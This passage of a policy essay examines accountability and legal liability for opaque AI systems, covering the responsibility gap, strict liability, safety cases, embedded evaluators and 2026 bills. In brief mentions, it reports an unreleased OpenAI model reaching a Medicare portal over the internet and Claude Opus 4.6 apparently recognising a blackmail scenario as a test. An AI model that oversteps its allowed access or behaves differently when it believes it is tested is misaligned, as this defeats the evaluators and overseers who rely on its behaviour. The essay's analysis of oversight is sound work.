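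General-purpose models cause a further difficulty. A company that trains a language model doesn't decide that it is fit to assess loans, and may not know that a lender uses it for this. The lender is partly answerable, since it chose to use the model and can test it on old applications. But it can't inspect the training data or correct the weights. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies with little ability to test or fix the underlying model.

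The developer still decides when a model is ready for its staff, for the public, or for a connection to the internet. OpenAI let an unreleased model use the internet before the model reached the Medicare portal, and a forum can ask why OpenAI thought that was safe. Kroll's argument therefore still holds if the forum asks about each decision rather than the purpose of the whole model. It is harder to say what would have justified that decision. The lender can set a maximum error rate for its network, but a developer has no comparable way to measure whether a model is "good enough to answer whatever people ask". Developers instead test for particular dangers, and may miss the ones they didn't think of.

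### The responsibility gap

The programmer and philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can fairly hold the makers of learning machines responsible for everything the machines do. In his view, people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.

The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual. Everyone knows how a candle works, for example, so if someone burns down his own house with one, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user would expect that.

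Matthias contrasts this with an elevator system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It tries different ways of assigning elevators to floors and keeps those that reduce waiting times. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may have proved that the system will eventually come close to the best average waiting time, but it could not have predicted this delay, because the system had changed its own settings since it was installed. The manufacturer also can't remove such errors, because the system learns by making them. Matthias thinks that people will not give up machines like this, and that no one will therefore be responsible for some of the harms they cause.

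Unlike the elevators, most current language models have weights that stay fixed while people use them. Matthias's problem still applies to them, because it arises whenever makers can't predict how their machines will behave, and even fixed models surprise the companies that trained them.

Matthias's conclusion is too broad, though, because the argument treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. Courts have long made companies pay for harm they could not have predicted, as New Jersey's did in *Beshada*. In a footnote, Matthias also accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators without proper warnings, which is the kind of decision Kroll wants forums to examine. The remaining gap is in blame, when a careful maker sold a machine with proper warnings and the machine did something nobody chose or foresaw.

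Some philosophers would fill that gap without blaming anyone. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) argues that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design even when they are not to blame for the harm. Parents do something similar when they apologise for a window their child broke and pay for it. In *Learning robots and human responsibility*, Marino and Tamburrini (2006) likewise say that policies on responsibility have to take into account the limits on predicting what learning robots will do. Matthias later put more emphasis on power. The Irish Times (2023) reported him as saying that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. This is closer to Kroll, who thinks that opacity comes from the power of those who control a system.

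### Judging the care that makers took

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2020), in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people remain responsible for a system that learns. They still choose the algorithm and the training data, and decide when the model has learned enough and how to test it. They can record all of this, and a forum can check whether they followed good practice. Auditors who examine a company similarly use records, and sometimes witnesses, to see whether people followed the right procedures, without asking how the employees' brain cells work.

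Bryson would treat a failure to keep such records as negligence. If a model's outputs vary by chance, the developer can measure their probabilities. Courts already accept probabilities for medical treatments.

This reply works well against a maker that says "the machine learned it by itself", but less well against one that was careful. Anthropic's records for its Claude 4 models, for example, would probably not have alerted an auditor to the gap in the models' training. Records can show that a company was careful without showing that it was careful about the right thing. And if the pump company followed the best practice of its day, the injured patient gets no compensation under a test of care.

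Bryson has since given software developers a stricter rule. InfoQ (2026) reports her as saying that people should not deliver a product if they can't tell whether its outputs are okay. The lender could follow this rule by waiting to see which borrowers repay. Taken literally, the rule would keep general-purpose models out of many of their current uses, because users often ask them questions whose answers nobody checks.

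### Using a model that people can read

Matthias suggested that the elevator manufacturer might have had no safer system to sell. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disagrees for many important decisions. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

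Rudin's best-known example is an alternative to COMPAS that can be stated in one sentence. It predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A computer found this rule in the data, and Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS. Eric Loomis could have read such a rule, seen how it used his sex, and argued about it in court.

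*Think About the Stakeholders First!* (Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich, 2022) also cites growing evidence that transparent systems lose little or no accuracy. Most of the successes involve data that fit in a table, such as ages, incomes and numbers of convictions. The lender's forty items are data of this kind, so Rudin's rule could well require the lender to give up its network. Nobody has an interpretable model that can write computer code or discuss a medical scan as well as a large language model can, so the rule has no effect on those tasks.

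Rudin also makes a milder proposal: organisations using a black box should report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. If the lender kept its network after this comparison, it could no longer tell a forum that the opacity was unavoidable. It would have to say how many bad loans the network prevents and why that justifies leaving applicants without a clear reason for its decisions.

### Making the maker pay

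Strict liability holds a maker responsible for harm regardless of what it knew. Doshi-Velez and Kortz point out that American product law uses it to put the burden of inspecting and testing on manufacturers, who have the expertise and money for it. The Future of Life Institute wants to extend strict liability, which already covers ultra-hazardous activities such as blasting, to companies whose release of the most powerful AI systems causes a catastrophe. It argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence about design and training is inside a few companies' laboratories.

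Strict liability can also give makers a reason to look for dangers they don't yet know about. Suppose the pump's overdoses will cause €10 million of harm, and €2 million of extra testing has an even chance of revealing the problem in time. A company that must pay for all the harm saves €5 million on average by spending €2 million, so it runs the tests. If the company were liable only for carelessness, and no court would consider the extra tests part of ordinary care, the tests would save it nothing. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to know which tests are worthwhile, because the company has a reason to work that out.

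If no affordable test would reveal the danger, the company can't reduce its total costs by learning more. Strict liability then works like insurance for the victims, and may lead the company not to sell the pump at all.

BSA (2025), which represents software companies, opposes the idea. It prefers a duty of care that sets clear obligations for developers and the companies that use their systems, and makes them liable if they don't comply. Companies would then know in advance what the law expects. That is an advantage where people agree on what careful work looks like, but they do not yet agree on this for learned models. A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would let people sue developers on either basis. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) notes that the draft would also stop companies from enforcing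 contracts that unreasonably limit their liability.

Even under strict liability, the patient has to show that the pump caused her collapse. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 feverish patients would collapse without the pump, and 25 do with it. The pump is responsible for 15 of the 25 cases, or 60 per cent, but the figures don't show which ones. A court that relied on these figures alone to decide whether the pump was more likely than not the cause would compensate all 25 patients. If only 18 patients collapsed with the pump, it would be responsible for 8 of the cases, or 44 per cent, and the court would compensate nobody. Doshi-Velez and Kortz argue more generally that statistics about a system can't settle who is to blame for a particular decision.

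A record of each dose would solve much of this problem, because it would show which patients received too much insulin. The EU's new presumptions would help patients who lack such a record. Causation is harder to prove when a language model gives someone bad advice, because the person also chose to follow it.

Even if the pump company compensated the patient within a week, it might never say what went wrong or whether other patients are at risk. In Bovens's terms, she would get a consequence without an account, and a regulator would have to demand the account separately.

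A company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer has assets of €100 million and its model has a 1 per cent chance of causing €1 billion of damage. The average damage is €10 million, but the developer can lose at most €100 million, so its average loss is €1 million. It would not spend €3 million to remove the danger, even though doing so would leave society €7 million better off on average. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment proof" problem in 1986.

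Compulsory insurance is one answer. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act requires the operators of nuclear power plants to carry insurance and to share the cost of a very large accident. Before setting a price, an insurer would also want to know how a developer tests its models. But insurers base their prices on past losses, and nobody has records of the catastrophes that the Future of Life Institute has in mind.

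### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Patients took aspirin for more than 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. Chesterman observes in *AI's "Black Box" Problem* that regulators don't refuse a medicine just because nobody knows precisely how it works, as long as trials show it does more good than harm. In a typical trial, researchers divide patients into two groups at random and give the drug to only one. If that group does clearly better, the drug is probably the reason.

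Matthias would not accept this as an answer for learning machines. In another footnote in *The responsibility gap*, he imagines that 97 per cent of elevators work almost perfectly, and dismisses the figure as useless for deciding who is responsible for an error. He is right about a single error, but the figure is very useful to a forum that has to judge whether the manufacturer should have sold the elevators.

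This approach would suit the pump. Researchers could compare patients who use it with patients who use an older pump, and a regulator could approve it for the groups in which it did better. The trial might still miss the overdose. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 74 per cent chance of including no cases. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after a drug goes on sale, and sometimes withdraw it. AI developers have an advantage because they can run a simulated test many thousands of times before release.

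The comparison with drug approval works less well for general-purpose models. A regulator approves a drug for a particular condition, so the trial has something specific to measure, but people use a language model for almost anything. Doctors sometimes prescribe drugs for other conditions, but this is the exception, and a trained person makes the decision. A drug's formula also stays the same from year to year, while a developer may replace its model within months.

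Unlike a drug, a product that contains software can react to being in a trial. Chesterman mentions that Volkswagen wrote code that gamed emissions tests, making its cars seem cleaner than they were on the road. Claude Opus 4.6's activations showed signs that it was treating the blackmail scenario as a test, without anyone having to write code to make it do so.

Chesterman doubts that the medical approach suits legal decisions, because courts must assess each case individually rather than forecast from a large group.

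### Rules and practices in late 2026

In Bovens's definition, an actor gives an account, a forum questions and judges it, and the actor may face consequences. Recent measures supply different parts of this:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In force | An actor who can't pass the blame to the machine | An account of what happened |
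| OpenAI's safety cases | In use within the company | Written reasons for a decision | A forum outside the company |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Announced in October and November | Outsiders who ask questions and publish judgments | Power to impose penalties |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government testing, power to block a release, liability | Legal force |

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (California Civil Code, section 1714.46). The legislature acted before the argument had ever succeeded. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) gives one example of a company that tried it. Air Canada's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim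 a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

Bryson had warned against this kind of argument. Courts deter people and companies with the threat of fines or prison, which means nothing to a machine. Holding the AI itself accountable would make it "the ultimate shell company", a legal front that takes the blame and protects the people behind it. In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote AB 316, pointed to cases in which AI had coaxed children into harming themselves.

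Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would also keep out evidence about causation and foreseeability. Legislators amended it in September 2025, and the final text expressly allows such evidence, along with evidence that someone else was partly at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

The amendment matters a great deal for makers who don't understand their machines. Matthias's elevator manufacturer could say that the elevators changed their own settings and that it could not have predicted the delay. AB 316 rules out the first excuse but leaves the second. If the patient accuses the pump company of carelessness, the company can't blame the model, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the overdose.

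In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it now uses safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Kroll recommended much the same in 2018. Engineers of aircraft and other dangerous machines write similar documents, which Kroll calls assurance cases, to convince a sceptical expert that the machine works as intended.

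A safety case breaks a general claim into smaller ones that people can check. To argue that a model can't reach the internet during training, a developer might claim that the training computers have no outside connection, that nobody can add one without approval, and that an alarm would reveal any traffic. The developer could support each claim with tests and inspections, without understanding the model. A claim that the model would behave well even with a connection is much harder to support, because it depends on predicting what the model will do.

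Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and missed the danger that a competent safety case would have revealed. British operators of offshore oil platforms have to submit their safety cases to a regulator, which can reject them. OpenAI reviews its own safety cases, so it is both the actor that gives the account and the forum that judges it.

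**Evaluators inside the companies.** On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI described its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

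These evaluators can ask follow-up questions, which readers of a system card can't. They have also been willing to criticise, as when METR said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. But when METR published its own assessment of that acceleration on 5 November, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers have to take METR's conclusion largely on trust.

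Anthropic compared the METR staff to bank examiners who work permanently inside a bank. But bank examiners work for a regulator that can issue orders, and a bank can't ask them to leave. In a letter to Senate leaders a month earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had objected that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

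*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Anthropic has also proposed a federal law under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. They would have to report any imminent risk of catastrophe within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

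The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would avoid that conflict by putting government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test models before the company's own staff could use them, and also before release. The government would set safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

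The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as an agent breaking into an organisation's website. A developer could then no longer escape liability by saying that it had not intended what its model did, as OpenAI said about the Medicare portal. How much ignorance would still protect a developer depends on whether the final text lets it argue that it took reasonable care.

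As of 4 December 2026, the draft had one Republican backer, Maloy, and Congress had not voted on it. If it passed, the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem because the models change so quickly.
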